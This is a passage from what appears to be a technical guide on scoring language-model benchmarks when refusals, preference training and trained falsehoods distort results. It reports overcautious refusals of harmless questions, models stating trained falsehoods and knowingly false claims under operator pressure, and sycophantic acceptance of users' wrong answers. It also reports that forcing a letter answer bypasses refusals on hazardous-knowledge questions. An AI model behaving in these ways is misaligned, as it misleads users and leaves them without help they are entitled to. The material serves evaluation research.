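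A program that rescales the letters' probabilities to add up to 1 picks sarin with 83% confidence both before and after refusal training, because 0.80/0.96 and 0.040/0.048 are equal. This score shows which letter the model would choose if it had to choose, but not that a user would get a refusal 95 times in 100. If the training had cut the probability of "B" by a factor of 400 and those of the other letters by a factor of 20, the program would have picked chlorine.

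On questions with nine or more options, a refusal can count as an answer. MMLU-Pro has up to ten options per question, labeled A to J. The ninth label, "I", is usually the same token as the first word of "I can't help with that", so a program that scores the first token would record a refusal as a confident choice of the ninth option.

Programs also differ in how they handle missing option letters. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026), which simulates how people in different countries answer survey questions, takes the 20 most likely first tokens and keeps only the option letters. If some letters are missing, it gives them a capped share of the leftover probability. If no letter has a usable probability, it gives every option the same probability. On a factual test, this rule would make a model that always refuses look like one that doesn't know the answers.

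Adding up the probability of the valid letters before rescaling, as described in the last section, catches refusals of this kind but doesn't distinguish them from a chatty opening. To tell them apart, a tester can measure refusal directly. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) adds up the probabilities of a fixed set of refusal phrases, such as "I cannot" and "It is not ethical". The sum misses any refusal that starts differently, and it counts some text twice if one phrase is the beginning of another. The set also includes "No,", which may be the right answer to a yes/no question. A tester who borrows the method should therefore adapt the phrases to the test.

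### Questions a model refuses in writing and answers by letter

Sometimes a chat model doesn't refuse when prompted for a letter, so there is no refusal for the score to hide. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biosecurity, chemistry and cybersecurity. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) gave its 3,668 questions to two chat models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, both with the original lettered options and without options. They reworded 830 questions to make sense without options, changing "Which of the following genes" to "What genes", for example.

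For the lettered form, they took the model's most likely next token from its whole vocabulary and counted a refusal if it was not A, B, C or D. For the open form, they sampled ten answers to each question from Llama and eight from Qwen, and searched them for phrases such as "I cannot". They then grouped Llama's questions by whether it had refused them zero times, one to five times, or six to ten times.

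The models almost never refused questions with lettered options, even those they refused most of the time in open form. Their accuracy on the lettered form was about the same whether or not they refused the open question, and Epifantsev and colleagues found no statistically significant correlation between the number of times a model refused a question and whether it chose the correct letter. In several subject areas, accuracy on the mostly refused questions was at least as high as on those never refused.

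On this test, letter scoring still detected the model's knowledge despite the refusal training, which makes it useful for testing what a model has learned but close to useless for predicting what it will tell users. The evidence comes mainly from Llama, because Qwen3-8B refused much less often. The phrase search also misses evasions and unusually worded refusals, so some of the "never refused" questions may belong in another group. Such errors would make a difference between the groups harder to see, but they are unlikely to explain why a model gave a letter to nearly every question that it usually refused.

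A letter prompt does not always prevent refusals. On the opinion questions of Wang and colleagues, Llama 2 7B refused 51.4% of the time, and the 70B version less than 10%. Stricter format instructions generally lowered the refusal rate, which fits the WMDP result, but did not eliminate refusals. Models sometimes refused even when the topic was not dangerous. When asked whether hunting was a reason for owning a gun, one model apologised and said it could not discuss "harmful or illegal activities, such as hunting".

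### Refusals that look like ignorance

Grading the written answer catches refusals that letter scoring misses, but it can understate what a model knows. The questions in MMLU's "Moral scenarios" subject ask whether characters in short stories do something clearly wrong. Llama 2 7B refused to answer any of them, so it failed the whole subject when Wang and colleagues graded its text. Its first-token probabilities gave it a much better score.

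The overall score barely shows this. If the 57 subjects count equally, a zero in one of them costs at most 1.75 points. Llama 2 7B's written answers scored higher than its letters on MMLU as a whole, because the letters did badly for other reasons. Comparing only the two totals would hide the fact that the written answers were the worse measure in the one subject where the model had been trained not to answer.

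The drop in score can be much larger on tests of rare facts. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asked 201 models up to 1,400 factual questions, ranging from well-known to very obscure, and used the share of right answers to estimate each model's size. A refusal counts the same as not knowing. Li reports that refusal policies can lower a model's score by tens of percentage points, and therefore treats the size estimates for heavily safety-tuned models as lower bounds. Similarly, any score that marks refusals wrong is a lower bound on what the model knows.

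Safety training can also lower a score for reasons that are hard to separate. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), safety tuning cut a Gemma model's MMLU accuracy from 71.18% to 56.65%. The tuned model also refused 79.6% of harmless prompts in a separate test. Some of the 14.5-point drop may come from refusals and some from lost ability. Accuracy alone doesn't show how much each contributed, but counting refusals on the MMLU questions would.

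A commercial model's refusals may not come from the model itself. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it placed classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests, in front of the model. A blocked request produced a refusal, or went to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 if the tester had switched that option on. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter *The Batch*, reports that the independent tester Vals AI measured 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions, and 55.56% when every refusal counted as a failure. Opus 4.8 therefore answered about 38% of all the questions correctly. Neither score measures Fable 5's own knowledge of science, because the lower one counts questions it never got to answer as wrong and the higher one includes another model's answers.

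These blocks also change over time. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) reports that after the company retrained its biology classifier, biology-related switches to a weaker model fell by about 85% in its own testing. If one tester ran a set of questions on Fable 5 in June and another ran the same set in September, they could therefore count very different numbers of refusals, even though the language model behind the classifiers was the same.

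### A refusal among the options

Some tests list a refusal as an answer, such as the option "Refused" in the survey questions that Wang and colleagues used. Some models refused by choosing that option, with a reply such as "I select option 'B. Refused' to maintain impartiality", while others declined in their own words without choosing an option. The researchers counted both as refusals. Letter scoring counts only the first kind, because a model that declines in its own words does not begin its reply with the letter.

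The size of this effect depends on how the tester handles the extra option. Suppose a test asks whether a government censors its newspapers, with the options "A. Yes", "B. No" and "C. I would rather not say". The model gives a probability of 0.05 to "A", 0.03 to "B", 0.12 to "C" and 0.75 to "I", as in "I can't comment on political matters". The remaining 0.05 goes to other first tokens.

| How the tester reads the probabilities | Result |
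|---|---|
| Rescale A, B and C | Declines, 60% |
| Leave out C, then rescale A and B | Yes, 62.5% |
| Add C to the refusals outside the list | Declines, 87% |

All three results come from the same model on the same question. Santurkar and colleagues, who built the survey set, left out the non-committal option when they scored first tokens. This is reasonable if the tester wants to know which substantive answer the model favours, but the tester then needs to report how much probability they discarded. Here that is 92% of the total, which is everything except "A" and "B".

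The choice of test also determines whether a refusal raises or lowers the score. A cautious model that picks "I would rather not say" loses a point on an exam-style test but gains one on TruthfulQA, which counts that answer as truthful. As the "I have no comment" example showed, a model can assign a refusal a higher likelihood than the true answer even if raters don't object to the true answer.

### False answers in place of true ones

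On some topics, a developer may want the model to give an incorrect answer rather than decline. Casademunt and colleagues studied one example, Qwen3's replies about Xinjiang and other sensitive Chinese topics. To build a list of true facts for grading the replies, they collected 20 answers to each of 90 questions from GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model that answers accurately on these topics, and kept only facts that appeared in at least three of the 20. A model from a third company then checked the facts, which left more than 1,500.

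The researchers drew ten replies to each question from Qwen3-32B and a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, and had another model mark which facts each reply stated and which it contradicted. With its ten replies pooled, the smaller model got 26% of the facts right. That figure is a poor guide to how often these models are wrong in general, partly because the researchers preferred questions that drew a mix of true and false replies over those that the models always refused.

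The models can also recognise many of their own falsehoods. Casademunt and colleagues showed each model its own replies as if another model had written them, and asked whether they were accurate. The models separated truthful from untruthful replies nearly as well as GPT-4.1-mini did. Asking a model directly whether its last reply contained false statements worked less well. Qwen3-32B wrongly flagged more truthful replies this way, and the smaller model reported false statements more often after truthful replies than after untruthful ones.

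The models probably have much of the knowledge, and training probably keeps it out of most answers. They state the true facts in some of their own replies. The comparison is weaker evidence because the models might be judging tone instead of facts. A reply that repeats official phrasing may be easy to spot without knowing what happened. The comparison also left out ambiguous replies, in which the measures of honesty disagreed, and those would have been the hardest to judge.

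On a multiple-choice test, a trained falsehood is harder to detect than a refusal. A hidden refusal lowers the total probability of the answer letters, but a model trained to give a false answer may still put nearly all its probability on them. Training may instead have changed how the model ranks the options.

Whether the false option overtakes the true one may depend on the scoring method. Full-answer scoring uses the probability of the kind of sentence that the training discourages, so the false option will often score higher. Letter scoring is closer to judging a statement that someone else wrote, which the Qwen models did well. On WMDP, too, letter scoring detected knowledge that the models would not write out. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues saw a similar split in the model they trained on wrong answers. Casademunt and colleagues did not run a multiple-choice test, so it is unknown how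 often letter scoring would favor the true account on these 90 questions. A tester with such topics should run both methods and look at the questions where they disagree.

### When every option is wrong

A chat model may choose an option without finding it plausible. In *Wait, that's not an option*, Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024) asked models questions with two wrong options, such as "What is 0+0?" with the options 1 and 4, and told them to answer only A or B. A model scored a point if it said that neither option was right or gave the correct answer instead. As a control, they asked the same kind of question with one right and one wrong option.

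The table shows results on simple sums, with no hint that the right answer might be missing.

| Model | Version | Rejected two wrong options | Right when one option was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Math-7B | Base | 99% | 100% |
| | After preference training | 16% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Base | 41% | 100% |
| | Chat | 0% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Base | 80% | 100% |
| | Chat | 39% | 95% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | Base | 92% | 100% |
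| | After instruction tuning | 12% | 86% |
| | After preference training | 100% | 100% |

In all four families, the base model rejected the wrong options more often than its instruction-tuned or chat version. OpenAI's GPT-4o got every control question right but never rejected a pair of wrong options. However, preference training restored the DeepSeek model's ability to reject wrong options, so it does not always remove that ability. On 400 MMLU questions, the base version of Qwen2.5-14B no longer did better than the chat version.

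Góral and colleagues explain the pattern as a loss of critical judgement. They found the same tendency to follow the instruction in people, and suggest that human raters may pass it on through training data. Base models may instead have succeeded only by continuing the text with the most likely answer to a sum, since writing "0" earns the point even when the instruction is "Respond solely with A or B". Dropping the instruction also raised the scores of the models that the researchers tested this way, so some of the difference seems to come from how strictly a model follows the format.

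Newer models still do this, though less often. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the right option from 1,118 MMLU-Pro mathematics questions and told models to abstain if no option was valid. A wrong choice lost a point. The nine models still chose an invalid option in 9.9% to 52.2% of cases (11.6% for GPT-5 and 20.7% for Claude Sonnet 5). Lack of knowledge explains little of this, because the rates were only slightly lower, from 8.6% to 45.5%, on questions that a model had answered correctly in all three earlier runs. Doubling the penalty hardly changed anything. Telling models that there might be no valid option helped more, and cut Gemini 3.0 Flash's rate on such questions from 31.2% to 9.1%.

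These experiments graded written answers, whereas log-likelihood scoring gives neither base nor chat models a way to reject the options. The winning option may therefore not be one the model accepts. The program reports a choice even if the answer key has a mistake or a test on a political topic lists only softened versions of an event.

### What to record

The simplest safeguard is to grade every question as right, wrong or refused and to report the refusals separately. Some newer tests grade this way, with a "not attempted" category. The equivalent for log-likelihood scoring is to store the total probability of the valid options, the probability of the refusal phrases and the most likely token for each question, before any rescaling. If the test has a non-committal option, the tester should also store its probability and say whether choosing it counts as right, wrong or neither.

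The tester should also report results separately for sensitive and ordinary topics. In the invented figures below, two models each answer 900 ordinary and 100 sensitive questions, once in open form and once by letter, and do equally well on the ordinary ones.

| Questions | Right in writing | Wrong | Refused | Letter score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 ordinary, both models | 648 | 243 | 9 | 81% |
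| 100 sensitive, model 1 | 20 | 20 | 60 | 79% |
| 100 sensitive, model 2 | 20 | 75 | 5 | 31% |

Both models score 66.8% overall on written answers, but they behave differently on the sensitive questions. Model 1 refuses most of them but picks the right letter nearly as often as on the ordinary questions. Model 2 answers almost all of them, mostly wrongly, and its letter choices are hardly more accurate. It may lack the facts, or its training may have taught it to state false ones. It would take further tests to find out which.

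On the ordinary questions, the letter score is 9 points above the written score, because a model that sees the options can recognise an answer or guess. This is the gap to expect between formats. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found a similar one on MMLU, where multiple-choice accuracy was 9.2 points higher than open-ended accuracy across five models. It found no significant gap on another test, so the tester should measure the gap on the ordinary questions of the test being used. On the sensitive questions, Model 1's gap is 59 points, while Model 2's, at 11 points, is close to normal.

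Reporting accuracy on only the answered questions is a poor substitute for the counts. Model 1 would then score 50% on sensitive topics, based on the 40 questions it answered, which may be easier or milder than the 60 it refused.

The tester should decide which questions are sensitive before seeing any results, and use the same list for every model. Sorting questions by how often a model refuses them, as Epifantsev and colleagues did, works well for studying one model but badly for comparing two, because each model would have its own set of sensitive questions. Sorting by refusals also misses topics on which a model never refuses but states falsehoods.

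Refusals are easy to miscount. Wang and colleagues found that searching replies for the option letter matched the human label for only 55% of replies to the survey questions, and for 25% of those by Llama 2 7B, the model that refused most. Their trained classifier matched the human labels far more often. A tester without one should label a sample of the replies by hand and report how often the automatic labels match.

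For models behind a commercial interface, the record also needs the date and the name of any other model that answered. Artificial Analysis (2026), another independent tester, reported that Claude Opus 4.8 answered 9% of the questions in place of Fable 5 on Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test across many academic subjects. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives one score that includes other models' help and another that counts the tasks they helped with as failures. On SRE Bench, one of its tests, other models helped with 195 of 262 tasks, and the two scores were 22.90% and 10.69%.

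## Scoring the text the model writes

In generation-based scoring, the model writes a reply and the tester grades the answer in it. Lambert writes that this has been the standard for chat models since about 2024. The tester must choose the prompt, whether to show the model the options, whether to let it reason first, how many replies to draw, and how to find and grade the answer in each. Each choice can change the score, and some also affect how well the score reflects what the model believes.

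### Showing or hiding the options

Many test questions, such as "Which of the following is true of deserts?", have no single answer without their options. Keeping the options also lets the tester compare the written score with a letter score on the same questions. However, it can let a model choose a correct answer that it could not have written without seeing the options.

The wording of the options can give the answer away. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the options without seeing the question. It got 39% on MMLU, where guessing gets 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing gets about 10%. On the two-option version of TruthfulQA it got 83%. An ordinary chat model hasn't been trained to exploit clues in the options and may not use them. Without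 this training, Qwen3-4B got 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone.

Chandak and colleagues recommend answer matching, in which the model receives only the question and writes a free-form reply. A second model is given the question, the reply and a reference answer, and checks whether the reply means the same as the reference. This is easier than judging a reply without a reference, because the reference supplies the correct answer.

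They tested this on hard mathematics problems, where a rule-based program can check any written answer. Qwen2.5-7B answered the problems, and they measured how well each scoring method agreed with the program using Scott's π, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Scoring method | Agreement with the rule-based check |
|---|---|
| Full-answer scoring | 0.07 |
| Model picks from the listed options | 0.26 |
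| Model judges each option separately | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 judges the reply without a reference | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 1.7B matches the reply to the reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 matches the reply to the reference | 0.98 |

Full-answer scoring was almost unrelated to whether the model could solve a problem. The relationship is probably weaker for mathematics than for factual recall, which needs less working, because full-answer scoring gives the model no chance to work anything out. The comparison also assumes that the test should measure whether the model can write the right answer. If a model recognises a fact but can't produce it, the comparison counts its correct multiple-choice answer as an error of the method, although a tester interested in the model's beliefs might want to count the fact as known.

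For questions with answers in ordinary language, people graded 800 replies to MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond questions. Recent models matched replies to references about as consistently as two people did, and even Qwen3-4B came close. Without options, accuracy on GPQA-Diamond fell by more than 20%, and some models changed rank. Matching replies to references cost no more than multiple choice, because models wrote longer replies when they could see the options. They often solved the problem first, then went through the options again if none fitted.

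The main drawback is that many questions cannot be used. Chandak and colleagues had to drop more than half of theirs because they were too vague without options or had several right answers, and the rest leaned towards science and engineering. They did not test whether a model could get credit from the matcher by writing a vague reply or listing several answers. For a factual test, it is easier to write questions with one short answer from the start.

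### A fixed format or a free reply

If the model sees the options, the tester still has to find its choice in the reply. A prompt that demands only "Answer: C" makes this easy but prevents the model from reasoning. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) measured both effects on eight chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using MMLU-Redux, a corrected selection of 5,700 MMLU questions. The four kinds of prompt left the format free, asked the model to reason first, fixed the format, or gave five solved examples.

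Four people then read 1,000 of the replies and recorded which letter the model had chosen, or that it had given no valid answer. The researchers compared these readings with three automatic methods: letter scoring, which used the probabilities after "Answer:"; a pattern search for phrases such as "The answer is"; and xFinder, a pair of language models trained to extract answers from replies. The table shows agreement as Cohen's kappa times 100, where 0 is chance agreement and 100 is perfect. For xFinder, it shows the model with the higher average agreement.

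| Method | Free reply | Reasoning first | Fixed format | Solved examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter scoring | 74.7 | not possible | 94.1 | 90.4 |
| Pattern search | 90.7 | 84.3 | 97.9 | 97.3 |
| xFinder (8 billion parameters) | 95.8 | 89.7 | 98.4 | 97.3 |
| Two people | 98.2 | 97.0 | 98.7 | 100.0 |

With a fixed format, all the methods nearly agree, and letter scoring is a reasonable substitute for reading the reply. Letter scoring often picks a different answer from the one the model writes when the format is free, even though average accuracy under the free prompt was similar, at 58.3% by letter scoring and 59.7% by xFinder.

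Accuracy was higher with free replies on questions that need working out. On science and mathematics, accuracy as measured by xFinder was 43.6% with a fixed format, 46.1% with a free one and 47.2% when the model reasoned first. On the humanities it was 55.0% with all three prompts, presumably because those questions mostly test recall. A tester with purely factual questions therefore loses little by fixing the format, at least with models of this size. Molfese and colleagues tested small models that could write at most 512 tokens, so larger models might gain more from reasoning.

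Many testers let the model reason and ask it to end with a set phrase, which makes the reply easier to parse. Lambert gives the MMLU prompt for Tülu 3, an open chat model, which asks for concise reasoning followed by "Therefore, the answer is" and the letter in parentheses. In the free replies of Molfese and colleagues, which had no set phrase, the pattern search found no answer 5.5% of the time, and 8.2% of the time when the model reasoned first. Lambert cites a report that a mismatch in format can cut a model's score from 60% to nearly zero.

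Extraction models handle varied wording better but still make errors. One reply in the study explained that most Venus figurines come from Europe and then ended with "Answer: B. Africa". The human readers marked such contradictions as invalid, but xFinder took the final letter as the answer. When Molfese and colleagues built 1,000 replies of this kind, the larger xFinder model flagged only 1.9% as invalid, and it flagged 10.9% of another 1,000 replies that argued for several answers in turn.

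An extraction model may also answer the question itself. The researchers wrote ambiguous replies that supported no option, and for one kind the larger xFinder model still returned a letter in 58.9% of cases on MMLU-Redux. Of those letters, 68.2% were correct, far above the 25% expected from guessing. The tested model would get credit for the extractor's knowledge. A manual check of a sample of the extractor's labels should therefore include replies for which it returned a letter.

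### Why reasoning models leave little choice

Reasoning models are chat models trained to write a long chain of working before they answer. Suppose a test asks who was king of Britain when *Frankenstein* first appeared, with the options A. George III and B. George IV, among others. Asked for a letter at once, a model gives B 0.55 and A 0.40. When it reasons, it usually recalls that the book came out in 1818 and that George III reigned until 1820, and it answers A. Sometimes it recalls 1823, the year of the second edition, and answers B. The probabilities are invented, but the structure is general. If x is the question and z is one possible chain of reasoning, the chance that the model ends up answering A is

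P(A | x) = Σ P(z | x) P(A | x, z)

with the sum running over every chain the model might write. If nine chains in ten lead to A with probability 0.99 and the tenth leads to B, the chance is about 0.89. The letter's probability before any reasoning, 0.40, belongs to a different procedure, in which the model has no chance to think. The probability at the end of a single chain, 0.99, is also misleading, because by then the model has already settled on the answer.

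A tester can still force an early answer by inserting an empty reasoning block and reading the probabilities after it, as *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) does to predict from the first token whether a reply will be boilerplate. On a multiple-choice test, this would measure what the model answers without thinking. It may not be possible on a commercial model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 explains that outside users generally can't write the start of the model's turn for Claude Opus 4.6 and later models, which also rules out answer stems.

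A reasoning model's early answer still partly predicts its final one. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) found that when a model's first step pointed to a wrong answer, its final answer was usually wrong too. So a letter score may correlate with a reasoning model's written score, but it can't replace it.

Reasoning models also need a higher token limit than ordinary chat models. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026), reasoning models averaged about 4,200 tokens per reply on GPQA. A limit that suits an ordinary chat model, such as 512 tokens, would cut off most of these replies before the answer, and the grader would mark them wrong even if the model knew the answer.

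### One reply or many

The simplest option is to generate one reply, always choosing the most likely token. This takes the least compute and gives nearly the same result each time, but it doesn't show how close the model came to giving another answer. Reasoning models also tend to score worse this way. Lambert notes that they need a temperature above zero for their best scores, and that the documentation for Qwen's models warns against this method.

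Random variation in the model's replies adds noise to the score. Lambert reports a standard deviation across three runs of 0.22 points for MMLU and 1.48 for GPQA, measured on 14 models, and treats a gap of about one point between two developers' scores as noise. Log-likelihood scoring avoids this noise and can also be steadier when the prompt changes slightly. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025) told Llama 3.1 8B to act as various kinds of people, such as a woman or a migrant, and gave it 1,800 MMLU questions. Its accuracy had an average standard deviation of 1.3 points by log-likelihood and 2.0 points by written answer. But a steady score can still measure the wrong thing. The letter scores that Molfese and colleagues checked were just as repeatable when they disagreed with the model's replies.

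The tester can sample many replies and use the share that give each answer as its probability. If 14 of 20 replies name Mary Shelley, the share is 70%, whether they write "Mary Shelley", "Mary Wollstonecraft Shelley" or "the author was Shelley". Counting replies by meaning removes the competition between wordings that distorts full-answer scoring. At temperature 1, the share approaches the model's real chance of giving that answer as the number of replies grows, summed over every chain of reasoning that leads to it.

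Müller and colleagues tested this on up to 20 models and seven sets of science and mathematics questions, with ten replies to each prompt. For multiple-choice questions, they asked about each option separately and let the model reason before saying whether it was correct. The more often a model gave an answer, the more often that answer was right, and the share of replies giving an answer was well calibrated across model families. The confidence models stated in words, and the probability they gave to "True" when asked about their own answers, were mostly unrelated to whether the answers were right.

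Müller and colleagues also looked at letter probabilities. In most model families, though not Mistral's, instruction tuning pushed nearly all the probability onto one letter, whatever the question. Among reasoning models, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral also put nearly all of it on one letter after reasoning, because they settled on an option early. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 considered several options as they reasoned, and their letter probabilities stayed more spread out and better calibrated. The researchers suspect that differences in training explain this, but they could not test it because the developers don't publish enough detail.

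They also argue that once the letter probabilities have collapsed, no later correction can recover the lost information. Plaut and colleagues' results suggest this is not always true, since the letter probabilities of the stronger chat models they tested still separated right answers from wrong ones. A tester can check whether a model's letter probabilities still do this on a sample of questions before giving up on them.

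With ten replies, an answer's share moves in steps of ten percentage points and can easily be off by 15, so it is a poor measure for a single question. Averages over hundreds of questions are much more reliable. Each question also takes ten times as much computation. Most importantly, a model that repeats the same mistake in every reply gives a wrong answer a share of 100%. Müller and colleagues found no sign that this was a general problem, but they tested science and arithmetic questions, on which developers have no reason to teach a wrong answer. They also left base models out of this comparison because base models write long answers badly, so their result doesn't show how far chat training had moved the shares.

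### Correct, incorrect or not attempted

Short-answer factual tests often grade replies as "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". OpenAI's SimpleQA made this scheme popular. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) is Google's cleaned version, with 1,000 short questions and a corrected answer key. A language model grades each reply by comparing it with the reference answer.

The grade for a borderline answer depends on the grading instructions. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) reprints a set for SimpleQA. A hedged answer counts as correct if it contains the right fact and nothing false, and a hedged wrong answer counts as wrong, so "I think it was 1912" gets the same grade as "1912". In the version in *Cortex* (2026), "not attempted" covers replies that refuse, admit ignorance or are too vague to state a fact. A tester looking for dispreferred answers needs to separate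 these, because only a refusal suggests that the model may have been able to answer. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) adds a fourth grade, "unknown", for replies the grader cannot decide on.

With three grades, a tester has to decide how to score an unanswered question. Under plain accuracy it scores zero, the same as a wrong answer, so a model does best by always guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that training and testing both reward guessing, and that this is one reason models state falsehoods. Scoring accuracy only on attempted questions instead rewards declining. GPT-5 declined 13% of the factual questions in the FACTS tests and answered 55.7% of all the questions correctly, or 64.3% of those it attempted, according to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*.

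A net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones. A model that is right with probability p gains 2p − 1 on average by answering and 0 by declining, so it should answer only if p is above one half. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is a test of 6,000 questions built on this principle, with scores from −100 to 100. In the autumn 2026 results of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all replies that weren't correct.

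From these published figures, one can work out roughly how the two leading models divided the questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partial | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |

Fable 5.1 gave more right answers than Gemini 4 Carbon and more than four times as many wrong ones. Some of the answers in Fable 5.1's entry came from a weaker Claude model. Fable 5.1 scores higher if wrong answers carry no penalty, but Gemini 4 Carbon scores higher if the penalty is more than about half the credit for a right answer. Anthropic saw a similar tradeoff between two of its own models. Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right and more wrong answers, so its net score was about the same.

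Declining also depends heavily on the prompt. The research organisation Epoch AI runs SimpleQA Verified itself. According to its *SimpleQA Verified* page, when models saw only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64% and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. In August 2026 Epoch AI began telling models that the test is a guessing game with no penalty for wrong answers, and asking for a single best guess. The models it retested declined under 1% of questions on average, down from 15%, and it withdrew the older scores. Without the instruction, plain accuracy had partly measured how willing a model was to guess. With it, the scores make models easier to compare on knowledge, but they no longer show whether a model would warn a user that it isn't sure.

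### Twenty replies to one question

Suppose a tester asks a chat model which chemical leaked from the pesticide plant in Bhopal in 1984 and draws 20 replies at a temperature of 1. In this invented case, 11 name methyl isocyanate, which is correct, 3 name phosgene, and 6 refuse to discuss toxic gases. The tester could report any of three scores:

| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over all replies | 11 / 20 | 55% |
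| Accuracy over attempted replies | 11 / 14 | 79% |
| Net score | (11 − 3) / 20 | 40% |

Google's combined score for SimpleQA Verified, the harmonic mean of the two accuracies, would be 65%. A tester who took the model's most common answer as its final answer would mark the question right.

The choice of score can change which model ranks higher. Suppose a second model never refuses and gives 12 right and 8 wrong replies. It scores higher than the first on accuracy over all replies (60% against 55%), but lower on accuracy over attempted replies (60% against 79%) and on net score (20% against 40%).

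For a tester interested in belief, 79% is the most natural estimate of how strongly the first model favours methyl isocyanate. Like Hofweber and colleagues' credence, it leaves out evasions. But it assumes that the model would have answered in the same proportions if it hadn't refused. The share would be 85% (17 of 20) if all six refusals had named methyl isocyanate, and 55% (11 of 20) if none had. Drawing more replies reduces the error from chance, which is about 11 points for 14 answers, but not the uncertainty about the refusals. To reduce that, the tester would have to get the model to answer where it now refuses, for example with a different wording or with letter scoring.

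If the six replies had been "I don't know" instead of refusals, all the scores would be the same, although the two kinds of reply mean quite different things.

### The trained preferences in the written text

Grading written replies removes the first-token errors that made letter scoring unreliable for some chat models. But the reward tilt from preference training acts directly on those replies. Raters judged whole replies much like them, so a trained preference may affect a written reply more than it affects a bare letter.

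Refusals remain a problem when scoring the text the model writes, as in the MMLU subject where Llama 2 7B answered no questions. So does flattery, if the prompt gives the model someone to please. Sorokovikova and colleagues showed several models a user's answer to an MMLU question and asked whether it was correct. Where the user's sex made a statistically significant difference, the models accepted the answer more often from a woman, sometimes when it was wrong. When the models answered the same kind of question themselves, the persona they were told to adopt made almost no difference. A factual test that states the user's opinion or asks the model to check an answer gives the model more to agree with than a plain question does, so it may measure agreeableness as well as knowledge.

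Trained falsehoods can also persist in the model's written replies, and drawing more replies may make them look like firm beliefs. A model trained to give an approved but false account of Xinjiang might give it in 19 of 20 replies, for an answer share of 95%. Nothing in the count would distinguish this from an honest mistake except the one true reply.

A reasoning model sometimes leaves stronger evidence in its working. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on MASK, which measures how often a model contradicts its own stated belief under pressure from the user or the operator's instructions. When the operator's instructions asked for false claims, the model sometimes wrote that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids. In its reasoning, it recognised that these claims were false and judged that writing them would do little harm. A grader who read only the final reply would have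 marked the model as not knowing that the moon landing was real.

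## Scoring the base model instead

Preference training affects both the text a chat model writes and the probabilities of its answer letters, so a tester can't remove its effects by grading replies. In base-model scoring, the tester applies log-likelihood scoring to the chat model's base model, the network as it was before preference training, and treats the result as evidence of what the chat model knows. This inference relies on assumptions that are safer for some topics than for others.

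### The procedure

The tester first needs the base model that the chat model was made from. The chat model's release page usually names it, but similar names are easy to confuse. Mistral, for example, released v0.1 and v0.3 of its 7B base model, and testing one gives little information about a chat model made from the other.

A base model only continues text, so the prompt has to make an answer the natural continuation. The prompt should be plain text without the chat template. It should start with a line naming the subject, followed by about five solved questions in a fixed layout, then the test question and its options, and end with "Answer:". The solved questions should be easy and uncontroversial, and their answers should use all four letters, because the model may otherwise copy the letter it has seen most.

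Leaving out the solved examples can ruin the measurement. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) used a plain prompt without examples to ask six base models and their tuned versions whether German texts came from a person or an AI. In 23 of 36 combinations of model and text type, the model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts. The base version of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, answered "AI" for 89% of short chat messages with the two options in one order and for none with the order reversed. Adding 16 labelled examples usually made the answers more accurate, but adding two hardly helped.

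The program then scores the letters as usual, counting each letter with and without a space, checking the letters' total probability, and averaging over four orders of the options. If the base model gives sarin probabilities of 0.84, 0.71, 0.79 and 0.86 in the four orders on the question about the Tokyo subway attack, the average is 0.80. The tester should also try the solved examples in several orders, because reordering them changed Qwen3-8B's accuracy by up to 34 points in Verma's experiment. Scoring the chat model on the same plain-text prompt also helps, because any difference from the base model must then come from the training rather than the layout.

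The 0.80 describes the base model. To apply it to the chat model, the tester must assume that the base model's answer reflects what is true and not only what people often write, that the chat model has kept the knowledge, and that later training taught it nothing else relevant to the question. The test report should state these assumptions so that a reader can dispute them without disputing the measurement. For instance, it could say, "The base model ranks sarin first, with a probability of 0.80. We assume that refusal training did not remove this knowledge."

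### Why training should make a base model calibrated

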